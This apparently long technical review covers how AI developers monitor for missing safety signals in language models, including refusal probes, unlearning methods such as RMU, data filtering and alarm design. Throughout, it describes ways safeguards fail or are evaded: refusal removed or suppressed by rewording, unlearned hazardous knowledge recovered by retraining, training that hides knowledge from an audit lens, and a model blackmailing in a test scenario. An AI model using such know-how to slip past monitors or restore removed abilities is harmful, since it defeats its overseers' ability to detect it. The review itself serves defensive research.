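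Most of the features that changed had no clear connection to safety, and the researchers picked candidates by reading the features' descriptions. The size of a feature's change also didn't predict how well steering with it caused misalignment. An auditor who chose features only by how far they had fallen could therefore end up monitoring many irrelevant ones.

One advantage of monitoring the assistant persona feature is that it is normally active at the start of every reply, so inactivity there would be unusual. OpenAI's follow-up doesn't test this inactivity as an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

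### Changing behavior without predicting it

Steering along a feature can change what a model does even if reading the same feature doesn't reveal what the model is about to do. The 2026 workshop paper *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) tested three kinds of internal reading that had seemed promising as advance warnings, and none became a reliable monitor.

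| Model | What the reading did well | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Separated a fine-tuned version from the original, with an AUROC of 1.000 | Crossed its threshold before none of 143 audited turns, and in none of 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe opening |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Identified the subject of an unsafe opening, with an AUROC of 0.999 | Predicted what the model would do next with an AUROC of 0.801 at best |
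| Gemma-3-27B | Tracked emotion concepts in a blackmail scenario | Could not distinguish two matched cases before their inputs differed |

The Qwen result is a reason to be cautious about using a feature like the toxic persona to monitor individual replies. Even if a direction separates two models perfectly, activation along it can stay below the threshold just before one of them does something unsafe.

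For Llama, the probe had an AUROC of 0.801 but was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Fomin and colleagues also trained probes on one subject and tested them on another. In five of the six pairings, the probe did no better than its baseline. The probes had probably learned which subjects tend to produce unsafe replies, and this didn't carry over to a new subject.

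The Gemma failure is partly unavoidable. A model computes the same activations whenever it reads the same words, so no monitor can distinguish two cases until their inputs differ. The same limit applies to Claude's blackmail test, where the unsteered model blackmailed in 22% of runs. Runs with the same prompt have the same activations at the end of that prompt, so a perfect monitor at that point could report a 22% risk but couldn't identify which runs would end in blackmail.

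Fomin and colleagues also steered Gemma with directions for cats, weather, sports and geography, and the effect of the emotion vectors looked less specific by comparison. Random steering can also weaken refusal, so a change in behavior alone does not show that a feature's meaning matters. The results for Claude are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because steering toward calm and steering against it had opposite effects. They would still be more convincing with a control that used unrelated concepts.

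Other studies also found probes that responded mainly to the situation. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* examines a probe that seemed to detect malicious instructions on a computer screen, with an AUROC of 0.998. Its labels marked only whether the screen showed the kind of overlay that carries such instructions, so the score couldn't show that the model had recognized an attack. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* reports that high activity along a reward-hacking direction doesn't necessarily mean the model is about to cheat. Adding information about the context and the model's uncertainty improved the predictions.

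Monitors can give advance warning in some settings. *Goal-Drift Probes* describes probes that predicted three steps ahead whether an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B would fail at household tasks in a text-based simulation, with an AUROC of 0.989. They also worked on types of task absent from their training data. An agent that has lost track of its goal may stay lost for several steps, which gives a monitor time to notice. But blackmail can depend on a choice the model makes partway through its reasoning, and a reading taken before then can only estimate the risk.

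## When unlearned knowledge comes back

The safeguards discussed so far only hold back abilities a model already has, such as those it uses to blackmail, cheat or answer dangerous requests. Unlearning aims to remove an ability. A developer trains a finished model further until it stops showing some kind of knowledge, such as facts that could help someone build a biological weapon. If the training erased the knowledge, a monitor would not need to watch for its return. In many unlearned models, though, the training seems to have added a suppressor and left the knowledge in place. The knowledge can return when the suppressor fails, much as an extinguished fear can return in a rat.

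### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), one of the most widely studied unlearning methods. The developer picks a layer of the model and generates a random vector u of length 1, which stays fixed during training. Training pushes the layer's activations toward a scaled-up copy of u on hazardous text and keeps them close to the original model's activations on harmless text.

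forget loss = average over hazardous tokens of |a′ − c·u|²

retain loss = average over harmless tokens of |a′ − a|²

total loss = (forget loss) + α × (retain loss)

Here, a is the original model's activation and a′ is the new one. The number c sets the target vector's length, and α sets how much the harmless text counts. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token with activation (3, 1) has a forget loss of 3² + 7² = 58. If a harmless token's activation has moved from (2, 4) to (2, 5), its retain loss is 1. Training lowers the total by moving the hazardous activation toward (6, 8) and the harmless one back toward (2, 4).

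RMU cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing would score 25%. The model's score on a broad knowledge exam fell by only one point, although the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology. Linear probes on the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than guessing. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that RMU does more than hide the knowledge. But they wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers.

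The loss gives a reason for that doubt, because it is low whenever activations on hazardous text are close to c·u, whether or not the model has lost any facts. The changed layers can do this by recognizing hazardous text and adding a vector large enough to obscure the information later layers would have used. This learned suppressor is cruder than the ones that weaken refusal, since it disrupts many later features at once rather than suppressing a particular one.

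A 2024 research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, found such a vector in Zephyr. On hazardous questions, the activations suddenly became much longer at the layer that RMU had trained, and the model produced gibberish. Around that time, several groups showed that people with access to a model's weights could bring back much of what unlearning had hidden. The note attributed a large part, but not all, of RMU's effect to the added vector. The rest may be real damage. RMU's code changes what certain neurons write but not what they respond to, so neurons that once helped answer hazardous questions may now produce the vector instead. Early tests of this idea were inconclusive.

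The suppressor responds to words more than to danger. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares unlearning to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears. The triggers are words from the forgotten texts, and a single one in a harmless question can disrupt the answer. Dang and colleagues conclude that current methods "hide rather than erase" knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that RMU's changes are easy to reverse because they lie largely along the directions in which activations already vary most, and proposes making changes only along the other directions.

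### A network small enough to check

In a large language model, nobody can list everything that bears on one fact, so it is hard to tell a hidden fact from a deleted one. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, avoided this problem by building a network with 16 inputs, four hidden units and 16 outputs. Each input is a feature that is usually absent, and the network learns to rebuild all 16 from the four hidden numbers:

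h = E x

output = ReLU(U h + b)

The encoder E compresses the inputs x, U expands them again, and b holds one fixed number, called a bias, for each output. With only four hidden units, the 16 features can't each have their own direction, so they have to share. In the main experiment, features A and B lie in opposite directions along the same line. Removing that line to delete B would delete A as well. The ReLU at the output can instead set B's output to zero and leave A's unchanged.

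Samanta and colleagues trained the network to rebuild its inputs, then added a penalty on B's output while keeping the encoder fixed. To illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers, suppose each unit of B raises B's score by 1, each unit of A lowers it by 1, and the penalty has moved the bias from −0.1 to −1.

| Input | Score with bias −1 | Output | Score with bias −0.1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
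| B at 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | −1.0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| A at 0.6 | −1.6 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |

With the lower bias, the output is zero for every input, although the underlying score is still highest when B is present. Raising the bias makes the output reflect that difference again.

The trained networks behaved much like this. Across 100 of them, B's output after suppression had an AUROC of 0.505 for detecting B, which is roughly chance level. When the researchers restored the one bias to its earlier value, the AUROC rose to 0.815. Recovery was partial. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

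They also tried removing the minus sign from the hidden score. This made B's output larger but worse than chance at detecting B. In the table, A alone would then give 1.6 and B alone only 0.4. The output was usually higher when B was absent, with an AUROC of 0.159. An output becoming active again therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge behind it has returned, so a test also needs inputs on which the output should stay inactive.

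The result changed when the encoder could learn too. In 30 networks where it learned as fast as the rest of the network, the length of B's contribution to the hidden units fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.501, about chance. Much of this shrinkage came from training the other outputs. Training the other 15 with no loss on B's output still shrank B's contribution to 0.0025. The contribution stayed at 0.2 when the researchers kept B out of the inputs during the same training. Once nothing uses B, it only adds noise to the other features that share the hidden units, so training removes it.

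Even then, some trace of B remained. A linear probe on the hidden units scored 0.511, close to guessing, but a more flexible classifier built from decision trees still reached 0.722. Adding a little noise to the hidden units lowered that score to 0.502. When something is missing from the output, the hidden units may therefore contain a usable signal of it, a faint trace or nothing, and a failed linear probe is not enough to distinguish the last two cases.

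Whether an output counts as silent also depends on how strictly a monitor defines silence. When Samanta and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU, a smoother function, suppression cut the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUROC only fell from 0.853 to 0.851, so the almost silent output still carried nearly all its information. The experiments used tiny networks with known features, and restoring the bias requires a saved copy of its old value, so the figures don't carry over to language models, though similar effects might occur there.

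### Reading what the model no longer says

Larger networks show the same gap between what they output and what they still encode. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested image classifiers trained to forget one class of picture. Several could no longer name the class correctly, but a linear probe on their internal features could still identify it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a separate text decoder on each layer of language models, using some of the forgotten questions, and tested the decoders on others. The decoders could still recover the forgotten answers. The paper concludes that unlearning works mainly by making the model's final stage insensitive to information that earlier layers still hold.

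*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) found the opposite. After RMU, and after NPO, which treats the answers to be forgotten as bad examples, the paper's reading of the model's internals fell to the level for facts the model had never known. The conflict is partly about definitions, because the paper counts knowledge as erased if no prompt can bring it back, even if light retraining can restore some of it. The result probably also depends on the strength of the detector, as it did in the small network, where decision trees detected what a linear probe missed.

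Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, asked a more practical question: can an internal reading predict whether the knowledge will return? They used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. An older technique, the logit lens, feeds a middle layer's activation straight into the model's final stage and sees which words score highest. That often fails because later layers would have transformed the activation first. The Jacobian lens estimates the transformation. Over many ordinary texts, it averages how much a small change in each number at the middle layer changes each number near the end. The resulting table of effects is the Jacobian, J, and the reading is

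word scores = (output weights) × normalize(J h)

where h is the activation and normalizing rescales the result as the model itself would.

Suppose h is (2, 1), and the final stage maps the first number to "river" and the second to "Paris". The logit lens would rank "river" first. But suppose later layers typically turn each unit of the first number into three units of the second, and each unit of the second into one of the first. Then J h is (1, 6), and "Paris" ranks first. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the top words as what an activation tends to make the model say across contexts, as opposed to in one particular context.

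### Scoring 398 unlearned models

Song and colleagues worked with TOFU, a test built on invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model trained without the texts about them can't know anything about them, which makes it a clean reference model. For each unlearned model, the researchers asked questions that point to a forgotten author without giving the name, and kept only those where the model didn't produce it. They then checked whether any part of the name appeared among the lens's top ten words in the middle to late layers. The J-Access score places the result on a scale between two references:

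J-Access = (rate in the unlearned model − rate in the reference) / (rate in the original − rate in the reference)

If the name appears for 60% of questions in the original model, 10% in the reference and 40% in the unlearned model, the score is (40 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 0.6. A score of 1 means the name is as accessible as before unlearning, and a score of 0 means it is no more accessible than in a model that never saw it.

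Of 398 public models, 85% had more access than the reference, and the median score was 0.69.

| Method | What the training does | Models above the reference | Median J-Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | treats forgotten answers as bad examples | 46% | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | raises the model's error on forgotten text | 85% | 0.62 |
| RMU | scrambles activations | 83% | 0.88 |
| IdkNLL | teaches "I don't know" replies | 100% | 1.00 |

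IdkNLL is close to ordinary refusal training, so it makes sense that it leaves the knowledge in place. The NPO result agrees with the lie-detector paper, unlike the typical RMU result. But RMU models varied widely, and some that Song and colleagues examined separately scored only 0.05. Two studies of RMU can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they train the models differently.

To test the score's predictions, the researchers retrained selected models on facts about some of the forgotten authors and measured how much knowledge about the rest returned. To separate recovery from new learning, they gave the reference model the same training and subtracted its gains.

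| What J-Access was compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Share of facts that returned | +0.35 |
| The same, allowing for standard forgetting and usefulness scores | +0.33 |
| The same, among models unlearned by the same method | +0.45 |
| The same, with J-Access also counting words from the answers | +0.71 |
| Training steps before recovery | −0.70 |
| Share of facts that returned, in models that passed a standard forgetting test | +0.18 |

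Models with more hidden access recovered more of the unlearned knowledge, and did so faster. The score predicts recovery least well in the last row, which covers models whose unlearning already looks successful. Those are the models an auditor mostly needs help with.

The score also can't predict which facts will return. For individual facts, its AUROC was 0.504 in the version the researchers had specified in advance, and the best predictor they tried reached only 0.582. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route that many facts share, so retraining on a few facts reopens the route for the rest. If so, a monitor for one dangerous fact would track the wrong thing, because the failure occurs in the shared route.

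### Training against the audit

A developer might reasonably try to make unlearning more thorough by training the model to lower its J-Access score. Song and colleagues did this with two penalty strengths and compared the resulting models with others whose scores were low or high for other reasons.

| Model | J-Access | Facts that returned |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 28% |
| Moderate penalty | 0.57 | 35% |
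| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 39% |
| GradDiff, deep deletion | 0.09 | 2.5% |
| GradDiff, shallow deletion | 0.62 | 80% |
| RMU, deep deletion | 0.05 | 0% |
| RMU, shallow deletion | 0.59 | 70% |

The penalty lowered the score and made recovery worse. A separate measure of deletion, which copies activations between models instead of reading words, hardly changed. Evidently, the training had changed the knowledge so that the lens could no longer detect it, but had not removed it. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment used only three training runs per setting and the strong penalty also made the model somewhat less useful.

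The lower rows show that unlearning doesn't always fail. The deeply deleted GradDiff models kept a normal level of usefulness, and retraining recovered almost none of the deleted knowledge. The usefulness of the RMU models isn't reported, and a badly damaged model would also recover little. A single score is weak evidence of how much knowledge will return, since models with a J-Access of about 0.6 recovered anywhere from 28% to 80% of the facts.

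The same could happen to a monitor that reads activations while a model runs. If a developer trains a model until the monitor stops raising alarms, the training may only have made the signal unreadable to the monitor.

### What a monitor would see at the moment of return

When unlearned knowledge starts to appear in a model's answers again, a monitor could detect either the knowledge becoming active or the suppressor becoming inactive. The J-Access results suggest that monitoring the suppressor is the better choice for many unlearned models. The forgotten name was already accessible inside the model even when the model failed to produce it, so a reading of the name might change little when the answer comes back. An alarm based on that reading would go off for the forgotten topic both before and after the unlearning failed. It would still help find people who ask about the topic, but it wouldn't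 reveal that the unlearning had stopped working.

The suppressor is unusually easy to observe in RMU because the developer chose the vector u and knows exactly where to look. In the earlier example, a working suppressor moves a hazardous activation to about (6, 8), which lies 10 units along u. If the activation goes back to (3, 1), it lies 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 units along u. The 2024 note reports this kind of change. Without the added vector, activations on hazardous questions looked much more like the original model's, and their length was close to normal. A monitor that checked for anything unusual in the activations would therefore have detected less after the suppressor failed.

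As with the protective feature in the toy model, a low reading along u is a warning only if the text is hazardous. The monitor can check for hazardous text with a probe on the model's early layers. RMU changes the weights of just three layers, so the layers before them compute what they did in the original model. Their output must also contain enough information to identify hazardous text, because the changed layers rely on it to add the vector at the right time. The probe should therefore keep working even if the suppressor stops. Nobody appears to have tested such a probe together with the reading along u, and retraining that also changes the early layers could disturb the probe.

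Some failures would be harder to detect. If suppression depends on particular words, a question that reaches the same fact indirectly might never trigger it, leaving the suppressor intact but inactive. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models with questions that require several steps of reasoning. In their example, a model can no longer give Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent his country is on. In Llama-3.1-8B, one method cut accuracy by 63.5% on questions that chain two facts together, but by only 27.6% on questions that reason backward from a false consequence. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) similarly found that standard unlearning mostly suppresses the usual phrasing of an answer and leaves the key fact largely intact.

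The knowledge can also return in ways that the monitor doesn't track. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) restored suppressed answers while the sparse autoencoder features used to suppress them stayed at or near their set values. A monitor that checked only those features would have indicated that the answers were still suppressed. In all these cases, a classifier that checks the reply is still a useful second check.

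### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer who removes dangerous material from the training data before building the model has no suppressor to maintain. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used a list of key terms to flag documents that might help with biological threats. In one version, they excluded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the main training set. In another, they used a small classifier to recheck flagged documents during the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

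The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this was more than ten times better than the best methods applied after training, many of which fail within a few hundred steps. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the missing facts, which takes far more text than restoring access to facts a model still holds.

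Later work is less encouraging about filtering on its own. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They measured how much medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Approach, in the largest model | Medical text needed (million tokens) |
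|---|---|
| Filtering out documents | 0.10 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 |
| Filtering out individual words and word pieces | 0.23 |
| Filtering, plus suppression during training | 2.09 |

Filtering looks far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measure different things and use different models and filters. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its style and vocabulary, well before it can answer hard questions. RMU added little to filtering in this test, which fits the view that RMU mostly hides knowledge without removing it.

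The method in the last row is another form of suppression. Every 50 steps during the original training, Glarou and Jaggi trained the model to become *worse* at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. This multiplied the text needed for recovery by about 20 in the largest model, compared with 3 in the smallest. One possible reason is that the rest of the model adapts to the suppression as it develops, somewhat like the small network, where training the other outputs removed a feature they couldn't use. But we can't tell from the amount of retraining alone whether the model never learned the material or has a suppressor that is harder to undo. Even the 2.09 million tokens needed for recovery are only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model, and on medical questions the method's advantage over filtering individual words had disappeared by the end of the retraining.

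Filtering also has to happen before training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents, so removing whole documents also discards good data. *Pristine Models* (2026) found that, in image generators, keeping restricted concepts apart during training worked better than unlearning them later. It argues that unlearning is still needed because developers will sometimes identify a danger only after training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that filtering requires control over the whole training process, which most people who deploy a model don't have.

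With a filtered model, the danger comes from information in the prompt rather than from what the model learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it this way, for example through a search tool. This can happen without any safety feature switching off, so an alarm for a missing safety signal would not detect it. But the information has to arrive as text, so a monitor can check the prompt for it before the model answers.

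## How to design a monitor that notices a missing safety signal

The seven cases lost different signals for different reasons, so a monitor that suits one can miss another.

| Case | What fell silent | Why | What stayed visible | Monitor that would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movement in a monkey | Nigra cells | Suppressed | Striatal firing, then the colliculus burst | Alarm on a pause in cells that normally fire all the time |
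| Made-up answer about a familiar name | "Can't answer" features | Suppressed | Known-entity features | Comparison of familiarity with actual knowledge |
| Refusal edited out | Refusal direction | Removed | Harm reading, at least partly | Alarm on high harm with low refusal; test requests; reference model |
| Persona or elaborate rewording | Refusal features, usually only in part | Suppressed, undriven or both | Suppressors; sometimes the harm reading | Alarm on high harm with low refusal; watch on suppressors |
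| Softly worded request | Refusal features | Mostly undriven | The meaning of the text | Text classifier trained on soft wording |
| Drift from the usual character | Assistant reading, in part | Unclear; it follows the user's latest message | The conversation itself | Floor under the Assistant reading |
| Unlearned knowledge returns | The vector that RMU adds | Removed by retraining, or undriven by an indirect question | Hazardous text, in the early layers | Alarm on hazardous text without the vector; reference model |

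Most entries in the last column are predictions. The best-tested entries are the comparison with a reference model, for edited refusal, and the retrained text classifier, for soft wording.

### Why an alarm on silence alone fails

In the toy model, the protective feature is inactive on almost all traffic, because almost all traffic is harmless. Inactive features are common in real models too. Of the roughly 5.9 million Qwen3-8B features in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, only 35,831 were active on at least one prompt.

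The evidence that silence provides depends on how often it occurs in each group:

odds after silence = (odds before) × (share of dangerous requests with silence) / (share of other requests with silence)

Suppose 400 requests in a million get a harmful answer, odds of about 1 to 2,500, and the protective feature is inactive on all 400. If it is also inactive on 99% of the other requests, finding it inactive barely changes the odds, to about 1 to 2,475. If it is inactive on only 1% of them, the odds rise to about 1 to 25. A workable alarm therefore has to check for inactivity on requests where the feature is usually active.

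### High harm with low refusal

A monitor can notice a missing safety signal by checking the protective feature only when the harm reading is high. In the toy model, the combined alarm fires when the harm reading h is above 2 and the protective reading p is below 1. A separate alarm fires when the suppressor reading s is above 1.

| Case | h | s | p | Combined alarm | Suppressor alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
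| Plain request | 3 | 0 | 2 | silent | silent |
| Feature held down | 3 | 2 | 0 | fires | fires |
| Feature removed | 3 | 0 | 0 | fires | silent |
| Softly worded request | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | silent | silent |

The combined alarm catches both suppression and removal, but not soft wording. It only adds a condition to an alarm on h above 2, so it can't catch anything that alarm would miss. But it doesn't fire on requests the model is about to refuse, so when it fires on a harmful request, the safeguard has probably failed.

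The harm and refusal readings need to be independent. If the harm reading partly measures refusal, it will fall when refusal does, and the alarm will miss the gap between them. Mishra and colleagues tested harm readings one layer at a time at the last token before the reply. The readings were largely independent of the model's decision whether to refuse in roughly the first 40% of layers, but increasingly followed it in later layers. A developer should therefore read harm at the end of the request or in an early layer, and refusal in a late layer just before the reply. But in these tests, no layer gave a harm reading that was both independent and better at catching harmful prompts than the model's own refusal.

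False alarms will come largely from harmless questions that sound dangerous, which the model rightly answers. Training may reduce these false alarms. Mishra and colleagues took 236 harmless instructions and changed one or two words to make them sound violent or criminal. They allowed each probe as many false alarms on this set as the number of instructions the model refused. Probes trained on 2,000 examples of each class caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful prompts than refusal did. A text classifier trained on the same examples gained only about 3 points. The training data included similar harmless requests, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar ones.

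In some attacks, the refusal signal is high while the model keeps answering. Chua and colleagues note that when the signal returns during the reply, it comes too late for the model to change course. An operator could add an alarm that detects this pattern and cuts off the reply. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### 88 catches among 10,000 alarms

Suppose a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones, of which the model refuses 600 and answers 400. The table uses the recall Karne measured for an attention probe on indirectly worded requests, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

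| Requests | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 999,000 | 1% | 9,990 |
| Harmful, refused | 600 | 71% | 426 |
| Harmful, answered | 400 | 22% | 88 |

The probe raises 10,504 alarms, and only 88 of them, about one in 119, are for requests that the model would answer harmfully. The recall that matters, on these requests, is 22%, compared with 51% on all harmful requests.

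Also requiring a low refusal reading would remove at most the 426 alarms on refused requests, plus any on harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. If it removed only the 426, one alarm in 115 would be useful instead of one in 119. The combined alarm therefore barely reduces a reviewer's workload, because nearly all false alarms come from harmless requests that the model answers.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for one alarm in ten to be useful at the same recall. A stricter threshold could achieve that but would also miss more attacks. A second check is a better option. If it kept 90% of the useful alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, a reviewer would see about 79 useful alarms and 100 false ones. It would not catch the other 312 harmful requests, because they never triggered the first alarm.

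### Watching the suppressors

An alarm on suppressors is too narrow to use alone, since it catches only cases where the safeguard is being suppressed. Used alongside the combined alarm, it helps identify the fault. If both fire, the request's wording is probably suppressing the safeguard, and the operator can block the request. If only the combined alarm fires, the safeguard may be missing, and someone should inspect the model.

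The developer also has to decide which protective features to watch, and a small comparison suggests choosing them by testing what happens without them. In Qwen3-8B, Swain and Dutta ranked ten features by how closely their output aligned with the refusal direction, and only one of the top five lost activity when rewording succeeded. Their own score, which uses suppression and the effect of ablation, put four such features in its top five.

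Suppressors can be active in harmless texts too, so the alarm could also require a high harm reading, which would exclude many of those cases. In the toy model, an alarm that requires h above 2 and s above 1 still catches the held-down request.

### AlignTree

*AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) is the closest published system to the combined alarm. It measures the refusal direction at the last token in every layer. It also computes harm scores with support vector machines, classifiers that can draw curved boundaries between groups. A random forest, here 50 small decision trees that vote, combines these signals, and the system blocks the request if the result passes a threshold.

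Goren and colleagues also tested each kind of reading alone. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in a set of malware requests and in a set of prompts that tell the model to ignore its instructions.

| Model | Attack | No defense | Refusal readings only | Harm scores only | AlignTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Malware | 91% | 89% | 33% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Ignore instructions | 50% | 52% | 46% | 41% |
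| Llama-3.1-8B | Malware | 9% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ignore instructions | 43% | 44% | 20% | 18% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Malware | 24% | 21% | 26% | 10% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ignore instructions | 50% | 54% | 37% | 40% |

AlignTree beat the harm scores alone in four of the six rows, and it beat the refusal readings alone in five and tied them in the sixth. The refusal readings were nearly useless on the second attack, as one would expect if the attack works by keeping refusal low.

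A decision tree can express the rule "block if harm is high and refusal is low", but AlignTree's training doesn't require it to learn this. The labels only mark requests as harmful or harmless, so the trees could equally learn to block a request when either reading is high. A developer who wanted to detect missing refusal would need to label the requests by whether the model answered them.

For these three models, AlignTree added no refusals on four sets of harmless questions about common sense and school science. Such questions rarely sound dangerous, so the result is weak evidence of how AlignTree would handle harmless questions from security engineers or nurses. Goren and colleagues also chose the threshold partly for precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and precision depends on how common harmful requests are. If a monitor catches 50% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless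 ones, its precision is 98% when half of all requests are harmful and about 5% when one in a thousand is.

### Railway circuits and signals that are normally on

Railway engineers solved a similar problem by making the green signal depend on a continuous current. In a track circuit, a current runs along one rail, through a relay (an electrically operated switch) and back along the other rail. While the current flows, the relay allows a green signal. When a train arrives, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and short the circuit, so the relay loses its current and the signal turns red. A broken wire or a flat battery also turns the signal red, which delays trains but doesn't endanger them.

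US railway rules require this kind of design for every control circuit that affects the safety of train operation. Under the closed circuit principle, defined in section 236.786 (eCFR), equipment must go to its most restrictive condition if the normally energized circuit that controls it loses current.

Unlike the railway's safety signal, refusal features are off until a harmful request arrives, so a broken one looks the same as an idle one. A developer therefore needs a safety signal that is on during ordinary use. Two candidates are the Assistant reading and OpenAI's "assistant persona" feature.

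Even a normally-on signal can mislead a monitor if something imitates it. On June 22, 2009, a Washington Metrorail train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station (NTSB, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains*, 2010). Faulty equipment had produced a stray signal that the receiver treated as the normal track signal, so the circuit indicated that the track was empty when a train was on it. The circuit had failed to detect almost every train since June 17. A fine-tuned model that keeps its refusal signal but answers anyway is a similar case, because the signal no longer shows that the protection is working.

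### Setting a floor

With a normally-on signal, the alarm can simply fire when the signal drops below a floor. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested this rule on scores from a separate model that estimates how safe the text is so far. The alarm goes off at the first step where the score is below the floor. One of their methods chooses the highest floor that satisfies

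(safe conversations that set off the alarm + 1) / (safe conversations tested + 1) ≤ target false-alarm rate

With 99 safe test conversations and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, at most four conversations may set off the alarm, since (4 + 1)/100 is 5%. If future traffic resembles those conversations, the false-alarm rate will average no more than 5% over repeated choices of test conversations. The rate counts whole conversations, so the 5% risk doesn't apply separately to each token in a long reply.

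How well the floor works depends on the signal. Schirmer and colleagues tested the alarm with text-based scores. It caught nearly all harmful replies in one dataset, where the scores came from a model trained to spot harm token by token, but fewer than 80% in another, where they came from Llama Guard. Nobody appears to have applied the same method to the Assistant reading, which would need a lower floor than the one used in activation capping.

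An alert that triggers when the Assistant reading falls below a set minimum could catch drift during a conversation. It would probably miss a single harmful request in an otherwise ordinary chat, and it would also miss cases where the reading returns to normal before the safeguards do.

### Test requests that should trigger refusal

An operator can trigger the refusal signal deliberately instead of looking for a signal that is always on. To do this, the operator regularly sends the deployed model harmful requests that the intact version always refuses. A missing signal is then evidence of a problem, because the operator knows it should be there. Trains test a track circuit in the same way, because the circuit should detect every train that passes over it. Anyone who had compared the Fort Totten circuit's output with the known positions of trains could have found the fault before the accident.

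If a damaged model answers a share c of the test requests, the chance of at least one failure in n independent tests is

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

A model that has lost refusal almost completely, with c at 90%, would fail at least one of two tests 99% of the time. Partial damage takes more tests to find. Random steering made Llama-3.1-8B answer 4.6% of harmful requests on average, as described earlier. At that rate, 20 tests would reveal the problem 61% of the time, and 64 tests would reveal it 95% of the time. The tests should also cover many kinds of harm. Reading the refusal direction during the tests might reveal partial damage sooner, since the signal can weaken before the model starts to answer.

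*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a related check that inserts questions such as "What is 2+2?" into prompts and compares the answers with stored ones. Those questions would not reveal that a model has stopped refusing harmful requests, because it could still answer them correctly.

Other tests detect almost any change to a model at very low cost. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens over time. Even a one-token prompt can reveal a single step of fine-tuning. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the model's outputs. It uses inputs for which a tiny change in the model greatly alters the distribution of outputs, and it costs about one-thirtieth as much as alternatives. Neither method can identify what changed, but a detected change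 is a good reason to run the full set of refusal tests.

Test requests can show whether refusal still works in general, but they can't show that one user's wording is suppressing it or that a mildly worded request never activated it. They also have to use the same system prompt and steering as real traffic, because testing the model alone would miss faults in either.

### Comparison with a reference model

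An operator can compare the deployed model with a trusted earlier version instead of sending test requests. Hurtado's checkpoint audit makes the same comparison before deployment, but it fails if the trusted version has itself been altered.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, monitor a model as it runs. They find the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the model's weights, then record the highest and lowest readings along each direction on normal traffic. Any reading outside that range raises an alarm, so the monitor catches unusually low readings as well as high ones. The method flagged 93% to 100% of replies in which a hidden trigger had switched off a model's safeguards, with a false alarm rate below 1%. On three models trained to forget certain topics, it flagged 36% to 95% of questions about those topics.

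The range has to cover a lot of harmless traffic before false alarms become rare. With t directions, the chance that the nth harmless input sets a new high or low in any of them is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model with 40 directions per layer has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 1% would take about 256,000 inputs. In practice, the rate can fall sooner. A range also can't detect when a refusal feature fails to activate, because zero is a normal value for that feature.

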